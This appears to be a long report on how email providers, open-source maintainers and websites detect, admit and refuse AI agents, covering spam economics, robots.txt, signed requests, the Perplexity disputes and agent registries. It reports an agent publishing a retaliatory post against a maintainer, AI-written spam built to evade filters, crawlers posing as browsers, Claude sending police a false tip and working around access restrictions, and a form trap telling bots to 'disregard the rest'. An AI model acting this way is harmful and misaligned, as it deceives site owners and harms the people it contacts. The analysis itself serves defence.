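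*Laying it on thick* (Sloan, 2026) describes mail that is much harder to refuse. Sloan infers from incoming emails that a sender tells an AI system to find 500 writers and video makers, write each a personal message about a new project and send it from the sender's own email account. The messages praise the recipient's work, often mention obscure pieces of it and never say that an AI wrote them.

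An ordinary receiver has few reasons to refuse such a message. It passes authentication because it comes from the account it names. If the person uses Gmail, the sending domain is gmail.com, which no receiver can realistically block. Blocklists and spamtraps are unlikely to catch it, because the system looks for real people and does not need to buy an old list of addresses. Graham's word-based filter would count words about the recipient's own interests as evidence that the mail was wanted. The blog post *what will the next plan for spam be* makes a similar argument about AI-written sales mail from businesses with real domains and good reputations.

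Economic defences also assume that the sender wants to make a profit. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) describes an email from an agent called Kudzu, whose owner had spent $147.17 on computing and earned nothing. Sage spends about $10,000 a month on AI Village as research. Postage of a cent per message would have ruined the spammers of 2004 but would hardly have affected either of these senders.

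### One domain or a thousand

Suppose 1,000 agents each send 20 emails a day, 1% of recipients complain, and a new domain costs $1 to $2 for its first year, as some discount domains do.

| | All agents share one domain | Each agent has its own domain |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per domain per day | 20,000 | 20 |
| Google's threshold of about 5,000 a day | Crossed if a quarter of the mail goes to personal Gmail accounts | Never crossed |
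| Complaints per domain | 200 a day | One every five days |
| Cost of the domains | $1 to $2 | $1,000 to $2,000 |

An operator using one domain must offer one-click unsubscribing and would soon have problems with Google, since a 1% complaint rate is more than three times the 0.3% limit. If the operator spreads the same messages across 1,000 domains, each domain sends only 1/250 of the volume that counts as bulk. A domain is also a cheap pseudonym, because the operator can replace one that attracts complaints for a dollar or two.

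Even at $2 each, the domains add only a third of a cent to the cost of each message over a month. That is at least 20 times what Amazon charges to send a message, so it would matter to a spammer who sells pills to only one recipient in millions. An agent that asks for $25 could cover the cost of the domains with one sale for every 7,500 messages. It would also have to cover its computing costs, and Kudzu's results suggest that even one sale per 7,500 messages may be hard to get.

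Receivers can still find connections between the domains. A thousand domains registered on the same day and using the same servers look suspicious even if each sends little, and filters are stricter with new domains anyway. But there are no such connections when 1,000 unrelated people each give an agent access to an email account they have used for years. Each account already has a good record, and the accounts have no common operator.

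### A year of spam in one mailbox

Spammers already spread mail over thousands of domains. In *Banker's Hours* (Tow, 2026), Rob Tow, an engineer who runs his own mail server, analysed a year of his spam folder, which held 14,188 messages. He got a median of seven a day until mid-April 2026, when the number rose within a week to more than 290 on weekdays and stayed there. The 12,078 messages that followed came from 3,742 domains, an average of about three each. Three-quarters of the domains were active for less than a day.

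Nearly half of those messages contained a passage of ordinary, friendly writing, hidden from human readers, to make a word-based filter treat the message as personal mail. Spammers had tried the same trick in 2004 with strings of random words, but about 98% of Tow's hidden passages read as coherent English.

Some messages also included, apparently by mistake, the instructions given to the AI model that wrote them. The model was to keep the same offer but vary the wording and layout, and to add a different random code to each copy. Filters that recognise copies of a known message would therefore find no match. Other instructions forbade an unsubscribe link or a postal address, both of which American law requires in commercial email.

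This was mass fraud with AI-written text, but AI agents did not choose whom to contact. Its volume followed the North American working week, so Tow concluded that people were running the campaigns during office hours. The data cover only his own mail. He compared it with Microsoft's figures, in which phishing emails fell from 2.9 billion to 2.6 billion a month between January and March 2026, and concluded that a campaign had targeted his address. His data show that discarding domains after a few messages is cheap enough to be routine, but not that it gets past every filter, since nearly all of these messages had been caught and put in his spam folder.

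Tow stopped blocking individual domains and instead used an AI model on his own machine to recognise the offer, such as a promise of guaranteed insurance. The sender can easily change everything else, but has only a few offers that work. Tow says this method mostly succeeds. It would be less effective against the iLands agents, which offered everything from map corrections to video descriptions.

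### When a careful letter stops showing effort

People filter their own mail by looking for signs that the writer made an effort. Kafasis (2026), in *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox*, recalls that a fairly long, well-written email from a stranger used to be worth a look because it took work to write. By November 2026 he was getting dozens of such emails a day that were worthless, including an invitation to send a wedding gift to a man he had never met.

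In *Making Talk Cheap*, the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied the same problem among job applicants. They used data from Freelancer.com, where people apply for short jobs, and measured how closely each application was tailored to the job. Before AI writing tools became common, tailoring a letter took effort and so helped to show which applicants were good, and employers strongly preferred applicants who did it. That preference disappeared after the tools became common.

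Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market to estimate what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. Compared with the market before these tools, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures are simulated, not drawn from hiring records, but they show that good applicants lose a way to stand out when effort is no longer visible, even if they still write every word themselves.

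Strangers who write sincere emails are in a similar position, and perhaps a worse one. An employer who has advertised a job has to choose somebody, but a person who gets an unexpected email can ignore it, and probably will after 40 like it. Sloan complained that tailored AI promotion makes it harder for people to write to strangers about work they care about. A filter that catches more AI-written mail would help these people only if it could tell their letters from the imitations.

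### Open-source maintainers as recipients

Maintainers of open-source software also get unsolicited messages from agents. Anyone can report a fault in an open-source program or propose a change to its code (a pull request), and the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, have to read these submissions. Unlike Gmail users, maintainers usually decide what their project accepts, so they can write their own rules.

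In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. The project wanted a human to be responsible for each contribution, and it had reserved simple tasks like this one for people who were learning. The agent then looked into Shambaugh's history and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It later posted an apology.

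Shambaugh's refusal kept the agent's code out but didn't protect him from retaliation. Writing an attack on a named person used to take an afternoon, which deterred most people. An agent can write one after every refusal. Nobody knew at first who ran this agent, so Shambaugh could not complain to its operator.

Reserving easy tasks for people helps newcomers whom maintainers recognise as human. Scientific Python, a community that publishes guidance for research software, offers a sample policy that bars autonomous agents from contributing and requires people to open a discussion before proposing AI-generated code. The policy allows AI help with grammar and translation, but it also lets maintainers close a pull request without explanation if they suspect that an AI wrote all of it. Maintainers could mistakenly refuse a beginner with stilted English, who might never learn why, much like the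 sender of a newsletter that Gmail puts in the spam folder.

Another approach is to ask for shorter reports. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher complains about AI-written bug reports, which guess at causes and suggest fixes at length. He would rather have the command the person ran, what they expected, what happened, and the exact error. Providing these details takes a human newcomer very little effort and probably makes reporting easier. An agent can still invent them, but the maintainer wastes less time on each false report.

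In 2019, the curl project began paying people who found security flaws in curl, a program that a huge number of devices use to transfer data. AI tools then made it easy to write reports that looked convincing, and in 2025 fewer than one in twenty described a real flaw. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, ended the payments at the end of January 2026. The project still accepted reports, including those of flaws found with AI.

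Ending the payments discourages careless people and careless agents equally, so nobody has to recognise AI writing. It also takes money from honest people who find real flaws, which is harder on a student who hoped to earn something than on a researcher with a salary. A refundable deposit, like the bonds Loder and colleagues proposed for email, could have kept the reward while making false reports expensive, but some newcomers could not have paid it.

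Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a system called Vouch in the same month as the matplotlib dispute. A project using Vouch keeps a public list of accounts its members have vouched for or denounced. It can automatically close pull requests from accounts that have no vouch, and block denounced accounts. Projects can also use one another's lists.

The owner of a denounced account can easily open another, but gains nothing by it because the new account starts without a vouch. Friedman and Resnick would call this "paying your dues." An agent can also ask for a vouch, so the system works against agents only if members check carefully whom they admit.

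Human newcomers must also persuade a member to trust them before anybody looks at their code, which is easier for people who already have friends in the project. If projects share their lists, one vouch can get a newcomer into several projects, so they may have to do this only once. But one denunciation can also shut them out of all those projects, and a newcomer denounced by mistake would have to find out which project started it and persuade its members to change their minds.

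## How websites identify, admit and refuse AI agents, 2023 to 2026

Website owners, like open-source maintainers, can in principle write their own rules for AI agents. They can set their servers to refuse any request, and no mailbox provider makes that choice for them. But to refuse agents and admit people, a server has to tell them apart. This is difficult, and many owners leave it to Cloudflare, a company that carries the traffic of about a fifth of all websites.

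### A request with no enforcement

The oldest tool is robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on a website. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, when early search engines' crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) were overloading some servers. Each entry names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it should not visit. An owner who wants the site to appear in Google's search results but not in OpenAI's training data can allow Googlebot and disallow GPTBot.

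A compliant crawler reads a site's robots.txt file first and follows its rules, but the file does not stop the server from sending pages to programs that ignore it. The IETF, which also maintains the email standards, published robots.txt as a standard in 2022 and warned that its rules are not a form of access control. A mail server can reject a message with a 550 code, but robots.txt has no mechanism for refusing a request.

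A robots.txt file identifies crawlers by name, so a site owner has to know the name each one uses. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) combined four sources into a list of 63 AI crawlers and related programs, then checked which news sites refused them. About 60% of reputable sites refused at least one, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites had risen from 23% in September 2023. Each publisher may have good reasons to refuse, but an AI company that obeys every robots.txt file will end up with a worse selection of news than one that ignores them.

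Other owners want AI companies to read their sites because they hope chatbots will mention them. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a study of start-ups' robots.txt files, separates crawlers that gather pages for AI search from those that gather training data, since an owner may want to admit only one kind.

### How far crawlers obey

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested compliance by changing the robots.txt rules on real websites and counting the requests that followed. The mildest rule set a delay between requests, and the strictest disallowed crawling altogether. A crawler that obeyed the strictest rule would request only robots.txt, so the researchers measured compliance as the share of a crawler's requests that were for that file. A crawler that read the file and then took nine pages would score 0.1.

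Crawlers complied less as the rules became stricter, so the rules worked least well for owners who wanted to keep crawlers out. Crawlers that collect data for search-engine marketing complied most. AI assistants and AI search crawlers were close behind, which surprised the researchers because press reports had described AI companies ignoring robots.txt.

That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the category scores leave out any program that passes itself off as an ordinary browser. Researchers can sort a crawler by type only if it gives its real name. The score is also too high for a crawler that repeatedly fetches robots.txt but still takes pages the file disallows.

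### Preferences about what happens afterwards

Robots.txt lets site owners state which crawlers may fetch their pages, but not how the pages may be used. If a company uses one crawler for both search and AI training, an owner who blocks it also disappears from that company's search results. Google addressed this by creating a second name, Google-Extended, which owners can disallow to keep their pages out of some AI training while Googlebot continues to fetch them. Each company decides whether to offer such a name.

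In 2025 the IETF set up a working group called AIPREF to replace these private arrangements with a common vocabulary. Its drafts list a few kinds of use, such as training AI models and building a search index, and let an owner say yes or no to each. The owner can put the statement in robots.txt or in a header that the server sends with every page. A photographer could then allow search but refuse training, and attach the refusal to each picture.

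The drafts do not oblige anyone to follow these preferences. The DMARC standard for email also describes a domain's policy as a preference, but a mailbox provider that follows it protects its own users from forgeries, while an AI company that follows a refusal gives up text it wanted. In some places, the law may give AI companies a reason to comply. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets rights holders reserve their work from commercial data mining by machine-readable means, and a shared vocabulary would make it harder for a company to say it had not understood a reservation.

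None of this helps much with agents that visit a site to carry out a task. For example, a statement about training data doesn't help a restaurant stop agents from booking tables that go unused.

### One signed request, step by step

To set terms for agents, a site has to know which agent is making a request. Sites have traditionally identified programs by network address and by the user-agent string, a line in each request that names the program. Anyone can copy the string, so it is about as trustworthy as the name a mail server gives in its EHLO command. The address is harder to fake, but a cloud company may rent the same one to many customers in turn.

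Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the IETF, adds a cryptographic signature. For example, a company at agent.example might run a shopping agent that requests a page from shop.example.

1. The company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the secret one and publishes the other at a fixed address on agent.example.
2. The agent prepares its request and adds a header that tells the shop where to find the public key.
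3. It lists the parts of the request that it will sign, including the name shop.example, the current time and the time at which the signature expires.
4. It signs those parts with the secret key and sends the request.
5. The shop's server fetches the public key from agent.example, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature. A thief who copied the signature could not use it at another shop, because the name would not match, and could not use it next week.
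6. The shop applies its own policy. It can send the page, refuse with a 403 code, limit the number of visits or ask for money.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this a "passport for agents" and points out that it works from any network address. An agent's operator can therefore change cloud companies without losing its record, much as a domain keeps its email reputation when it changes servers.

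### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that agent.example is responsible for the request, roughly as DKIM, the signature used in email, does for a message. Neither signature shows that the sender is honest or welcome.

Unlike email, Web Bot Auth needs no equivalent of DMARC, because the shop's server reads the signature itself and there is no From line to mislead a person. DKIM also covers the text of the message, whereas a Web Bot Auth signature can cover as little as the destination and the times. It can leave out whatever the agent typed into a form, so it may be poor evidence in a later dispute over what was ordered.

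The larger limitation of Web Bot Auth is that the signature identifies the company that runs the agent, not the person who sent it. Everyone who uses the same agent therefore has the same identity to a website. A shop that has trouble with one user can either refuse all of them or put up with that one. Mail receivers face the same choice when many senders share a sending platform's address. Feedback loops eased that problem for email, but Web Bot Auth by itself has none.

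*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes headers that name the agent, the user it represents and its purpose. They would also carry a token tied to the user's existing account, so that a newspaper subscriber's agent could read what the subscriber has paid for without revealing who the subscriber is. The paper compares its signatures to DKIM, but its proposal relies on a registry of approved operators' keys, so someone has to decide which operators to approve. DKIM has no registry, and anyone who owns a domain can publish a key and start signing.

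*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) also notes that an ordinary script can use an agent's credentials, so a valid signature does not show that an AI model is involved. A shop probably would not care, because it wants to know whether the visitor will flood its server with requests or dispute the bill, and a script can do both.

### Cloudflare at the gate

Cloudflare's servers receive requests to its customers' websites before the websites do. *Proof-of-Agentness* describes two of Cloudflare's programmes: Verified bots, which lists registered crawlers and agents, and Signed agents, which lists agents that sign their requests. A site owner can admit all the crawlers and agents on either list without investigating them.

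In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites joining its service, unless the owner chose to let them in. Until then a crawler could take a page unless the owner objected, which is the opt-out rule that Congress chose for commercial email in 2003. Cloudflare changed the rule to opt-in for these sites without legislation. Owners can still change the setting, but many people never change a default.

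On the same day, Cloudflare announced a trial of a payment system called pay-per-crawl. It uses HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s and hardly anyone had used since. A website's owner sets a price per page. A crawler that requests a page receives the 402 code and the price, and can repeat the request with a header accepting the price. Cloudflare then sends the page, collects the money and passes it to the owner. At a tenth of a cent per page, 100,000 pages would cost the crawler's operator $100.

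Unlike Goodmail, pay-per-crawl pays the recipient and lets it set the price, as refundable bonds for email would have done. But a crawler has to identify itself before anyone can bill it, and one that poses as a person with a browser pays nothing, so the scheme works only as well as Cloudflare can detect such crawlers.

### The removal of Perplexity

Perplexity runs a search service that reads web pages and writes an answer to the user's question. In August 2025 Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking what it called stealth crawling.

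Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity still seemed to read pages they had closed to it. To test this, Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, forbade all automated visits in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity what was on them, and Perplexity answered in detail. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, it received requests that were identified as coming from Chrome on a Mac and were sent from network addresses Perplexity had never published. Cloudflare estimated that there were 3 to 6 million of these requests a day. In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

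Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, since most of those millions of requests came from a cloud browser service that Perplexity used only a little. It also denied that robots.txt applied. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, quotes Perplexity's argument that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant". An assistant fetches one page because a person has asked about it, whereas a crawler copies the web in advance to build an index.

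The first answer may well be right about the volume, which is hard to check from outside, but it does not explain how Perplexity could describe pages on domains that were days old. The second answer explains this better, because Cloudflare's engineers were users asking a question. If a person may look at a page, it is not obvious why a program acting on that person's request may not. That argument defends ignoring robots.txt, but not coming back under a false name after the site's server has refused the real one.

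When Perplexity, a well-known company, published its objections, the press covered them. A site owner who sided with Perplexity could write a rule to admit it. Perplexity's users had no part in the decision, and anyone who got a less complete answer because of it would not have known why. A small developer whose agent Cloudflare mistook for a scraper could write to Cloudflare, but Cloudflare would be reviewing its own judgement, and no outside body hears such cases. American courts would probably not help much, because they have extended Congress's 1996 immunity for blocking to the operators of email blocklists.

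Cloudflare also sells protection against crawlers and runs the system through which crawlers pay, so it benefits when website owners worry about them. Some blocklist operators had a similar conflict of interest when they charged for removal. Cloudflare did describe its test publicly in this case, a disclosure that senders listed by SPEWS could not expect.

### Whether a shop can refuse its customer's agent

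A court gave Perplexity's comparison with a human assistant its most serious test. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. According to the court's description, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and gets back instructions for navigating the site.

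Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Comet Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that, according to Amazon, the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke the company's terms of service.

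On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is in progress. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, customers cannot pass on their right to use the store. Perplexity appealed, and *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of both laws.

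On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the decision as the first federal appeals ruling on how computer-access law applies to AI agents. The judges thought Amazon would probably lose because the user "accesses" Amazon's computers, with Perplexity's tool as an aid. On that reading, Perplexity itself needs no authorisation.

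Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Both decisions were about the injunction, so neither ended the lawsuit.

Amazon's argument is stronger than the result suggests. It pays for the servers, and if an agent misreads a page and orders the wrong quantity, Amazon has to handle the return and the angry customer, though it had no chance to check how the agent was built. A shop can refuse to serve a personal shopper who keeps making trouble because it can see who has come in. Perplexity took that ability away from Amazon by declining to identify the Assistant.

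On the other side, people already use tools such as password managers and screen readers on their own accounts, and nobody thinks they need the shop's consent. Amazon has its own shopping assistant and sells advertising that an agent will not look at, so it has reasons other than safety to keep rivals out. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the Ninth Circuit that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". The law also has criminal penalties, and a broad reading would apply to much more than shopping. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's interpretation, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

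The court that overturned Amazon's injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent considered two statutes at an early stage of the case. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* reports that the court confined its ruling to the facts before it and left open liability under other laws. Amazon might still sue over its terms of service, or for trespass if it could show harm to its computers, as California has required since *Intel v. Hamidi*. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that shops and publishers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar". Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in a note on what the case means for retailers, more cautiously call it an "early and influential guidepost".

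The ruling also may not extend to agents built differently. The Assistant works from the user's own computer, while ChatGPT Agent browses from a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, which makes it harder to say that only the user is visiting the shop. If courts treat the two designs differently, developers will have a reason to run agents on their users' computers, where the traffic comes from a home connection and sites have the most trouble telling it from a person's.

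The court also did not order Amazon to serve Perplexity's Assistant, and Amazon can block the Assistant if it can recognise it. e360, an email marketer, had asked a court to make Comcast accept its mail, while Amazon asked one to make Perplexity stay away. Both lost, and in both disputes the outcome depended on what the company running the servers could detect and refuse.

### Why agents stay unlabelled

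Other developers, like Perplexity, kept their agents hard to recognise. Staufer and colleagues examined what the developers of 30 agents had published about them by the end of 2025.

| What the developers' documents showed | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Stable user-agent strings and network addresses that a site can check | 7 |
| Strings like Chrome's, and home or local network addresses | 6 |
| A cryptographic signature on each request | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |
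| No documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| A statement that the developer's crawlers respect robots.txt | 6 |
| No clear statement on robots.txt, human-verification puzzles or methods of access | 16 |

One developer, Browser Use, advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

The survey relied on public documents and did not test how the agents behave, so an agent with no published policy might still identify itself. Thirteen of the 30 agents were business platforms, many of which work mostly inside a customer's own systems and seldom visit outside websites. The counts are therefore a poor measure of what share of agent traffic is disguised. They do show that a site owner at the end of 2025 would have found it difficult or impossible to verify most of these agents, and that a site admitting only signed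 requests would have blocked 29 of the 30.

The email that Schneier published from an AI agent offers a reason for this. The agent wrote that it had a server, $4.75 and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. One rule barred it from claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked, and it declared itself an AI at the top of everything it posted. It wrote that no identity check had stopped it in twenty hours, because other barriers always came first. Four Mastodon sites required it to solve a puzzle designed for humans. GitHub refused its network address, which belonged to a data centre. A discussion site deleted its post because the account was less than a week old.

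The agent complained that bots had no way to request a label. It wrote that declared and undeclared bots "draw the same 403", so "every incentive in that design points toward concealment".

Nobody has confirmed the agent's account of events, and Schneier called the emails only "vaguely coherent". Some of the barriers were not specific to AI, since a rule against week-old accounts also blocks new human members. The agent's declaration also came too late, because it was in the agent's posts and the sites refused the agent at the sign-up page or by network address, before it had posted anything.

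Web Bot Auth would move the declaration into the request, where the server can use it, but it wouldn't give agents a reason to declare themselves. Once a site can tell that a visitor is an agent, it has a reason to refuse it, and sites currently seldom have a separate policy for admitting agents. An agent that doesn't identify itself and connects through a home internet connection is more likely to get the page. The complaint is therefore fair as far as incentives are concerned, and sites could address it with little effort by offering declared agents some benefit, even if it is only slow access.

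The agent had more success with email. It had set up its own mail server without buying a domain, and six of its seven messages went through. A smaller host refused the other one because the agent's IP address had no reverse DNS record.

Some sites set traps for AI agents in their application forms. A second email to Schneier, also from a self-described agent, reported on Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites. Of 257 Lemmy sites that asked newcomers to fill in an application, eight had put an instruction for AI models in the form. On the largest of the eight, the form instructs any bot to disregard the rest and enter the answer to 24 + 24. People skip the line, but a careless model enters 48, which reveals that it is a bot. Another site wrote its instruction in invisible characters.

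These traps barely burden real applicants, unlike most defences, though a person who took the question literally and typed 48 would presumably be rejected. They catch only models that follow any instruction they come across. The agent that found them wrote that it had not applied to any of the sites, because the question was there to catch agents that pretended it was meant for them.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

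All these tools depend on the site's owner knowing that an agent has visited. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, described cases in which the owner did not know. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several kinds of behaviour on real websites during the company's tests and everyday work. Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and said it had notified each agency.

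On 18 July, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip through a web page about an unsolved murder. The tip was worded as if it came from a person who might know something about the case. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

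According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and alerted the police nine days later, on 7 October. In its own note, Anthropic gives the date of the alert as 8 October and says it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

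Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department learned of the tip from Anthropic, then searched the site's records and found it marked as spam, so it had never reached an investigator. The filter kept detectives from spending time on an invented witness, but it also meant that nobody at the department had looked at the message or wondered who sent it. A spam filter on a murder tip line is also worrying because it may block a real tip from a nervous witness who leaves no name.

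Complaints about email go from the recipient to the sender. In this case the sender had to inform the recipient, which depended on Anthropic checking its own records and deciding to speak up. Until it did, the police could not complain, block the agent or ask for it to stop. A signed request would have put Anthropic's name in the website's logs in July, but someone would still have had to read them. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal testing until it is confident that its monitoring catches such actions.

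## Proposals for disciplining AI agents, tested against the email record

The Philadelphia police learned who had sent them a false tip only because Anthropic told them. Several proposals would give counterparties such information from the start, so they could complain to somebody or refuse to deal with the agent next time. Some would identify the person or company responsible for an agent, and others would publish how it had treated earlier customers.

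### Number plates for agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that training agents to behave well may not be enough to make them safe for strangers to deal with. It compares training to driving lessons and proposes equivalents of traffic lights and number plates for agents.

Identity binding would link an agent, or its actions, to a person or company whose identity has been checked. Counterparties need not see the name, because an intermediary could hold it and release it if the agent harms someone, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. Chan and colleagues expect platforms to lead its adoption, partly because fake accounts cost them money. They cite someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts.

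An agent ID would identify one running copy of an agent, with its own user, memory and tools, whereas a Web Bot Auth signature identifies only the company that runs the agent. A shop could use agent IDs to refuse one troublesome user's agent and keep serving the rest.

An ID could also carry certificates, in which an auditor vouches for something the counterparty can't check, such as whether the agent deletes confidential information after a negotiation. If enough counterparties refused uncertified agents, developers would have a reason to build agents that qualify. But an earlier certifier, TRUSTe, often approved websites' privacy policies without checking them, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Sites that visitors have reason to doubt probably gain the most from a certificate.

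Chan and colleagues also suggested separate entrances for agents, with simpler pages and looser limits on the number of requests. These entrances would give agents a reason to declare themselves, which they mostly lack today. The researchers warned that the opportunity might not last, because agents would soon learn to use pages designed for people. Perplexity's Comet already shops on Amazon's ordinary pages.

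These proposals would all reduce privacy somewhat. For example, a leak from the intermediary could expose a whistleblower who used an agent to contact a journalist. Chan and colleagues accept that identity binding may not suit every use.

### A record of who authorised the email

In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes an email that arrived on 8 September 2026 from "Christopher", an agent on iLands, an app whose agents write to strangers to find work. Christopher argued that Kgomo's publishing tool was competing with the wrong rival and offered to write a short memo about this for a fee. The agent disclosed that an AI had written the email and added that "no is a complete answer".

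Kgomo asks whether an agent's message is relevant, whether anyone invited it, and whether the sender stops when told to. Christopher's message was relevant, so Kgomo had to consider whether its criticism was right, which made it harder to dismiss than ordinary spam. If many agents write this well, recipients may not have time to consider every message that deserves it.

Kgomo proposes that an agent should have to carry a verifiable account of its delegation to earn the right to contact someone. The account would state that an agent is writing, whose authority it is using, what that authority permits, and how to reach someone who can stop it or answer for it. The account needs to include what the authority permits because a human may oversee some of an agent's actions but not others. An agent that introduced itself as a journalist told the researcher Toby Ord that a human reviewed its decisions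 about publication, but that does not mean a human had approved writing to Ord.

HDP, a design that Dalugoda described on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, comes close to this. A person signs an authorisation, and every agent that works on the task adds a signed record of what it contributed. An email can show the whole chain of records or link to it. Suppose Smith authorises an agent to send 50 enquiries, and the agent hands the writing to another agent. Jones, who receives one, could see that Smith authorised it, and Jones's provider could count complaints against Smith instead of against an agent name that can change.

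The record would prove that Smith authorised the message, but not that Jones wanted it, and Smith could also authorise a million enquiries. A delegation record would also be difficult to make compulsory. Google could require authentication from all bulk senders because any of them can provide it, but only agents would need a delegation record, and an agent that left it out would look like a person.

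### How an open registry collects ratings

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a standard for recording AI agents' identities and ratings on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. It is designed to let agents from different organisations deal with each other without already trusting each other. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and spread to other blockchains within weeks.

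1. An agent's owner registers it and gets a numbered identity, which can point to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it.
2. A customer, who may be another agent, reads the file and the agent's ratings.
3. The customer pays, outside the registry, and the agent does the work.
4. The customer records a rating. This is a number, with optional labels for what it measures and an optional link to evidence such as proof of payment.
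5. The next customer chooses which reviewers to count, and the registry averages their ratings.

In the 2025 draft, an agent that accepted a job also authorised the customer to rate it, so each rating was tied to a job. The version that went live lets anyone rate an agent except its owner and operators. An owner can avoid this restriction by opening another account.

An agent can also keep a good rating after its owner or model changes. The later text of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard makes identities transferable, so a buyer can acquire an agent together with its record. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that the identity does not cover the AI model behind the agent. An owner can replace the model with a worse one and keep the rating. Email has a similar weakness because people can sell domains, but receivers soon notice when a domain's mail changes.

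### What the registries contain

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
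| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of adding a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registered agents are placeholders. Reserving a name for later is harmless, but few owners who initially left the entry blank filled it in after the first day.

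The ratings are worse. Reviewers use the same field for scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and even dollars of revenue, so an average may mean nothing. Because the registry accepts almost any number, one reviewer can also set the average at will. To move an agent with *n* ratings and an average of *m* to a target *t*, the reviewer submits

(n + 1)t − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

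Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would stop this trick but not other manipulation. An agent with four ratings that average 80 could raise its average to 90 with four perfect scores, which would cost about a cent on Base, and the typical agent needed only one perfect score.

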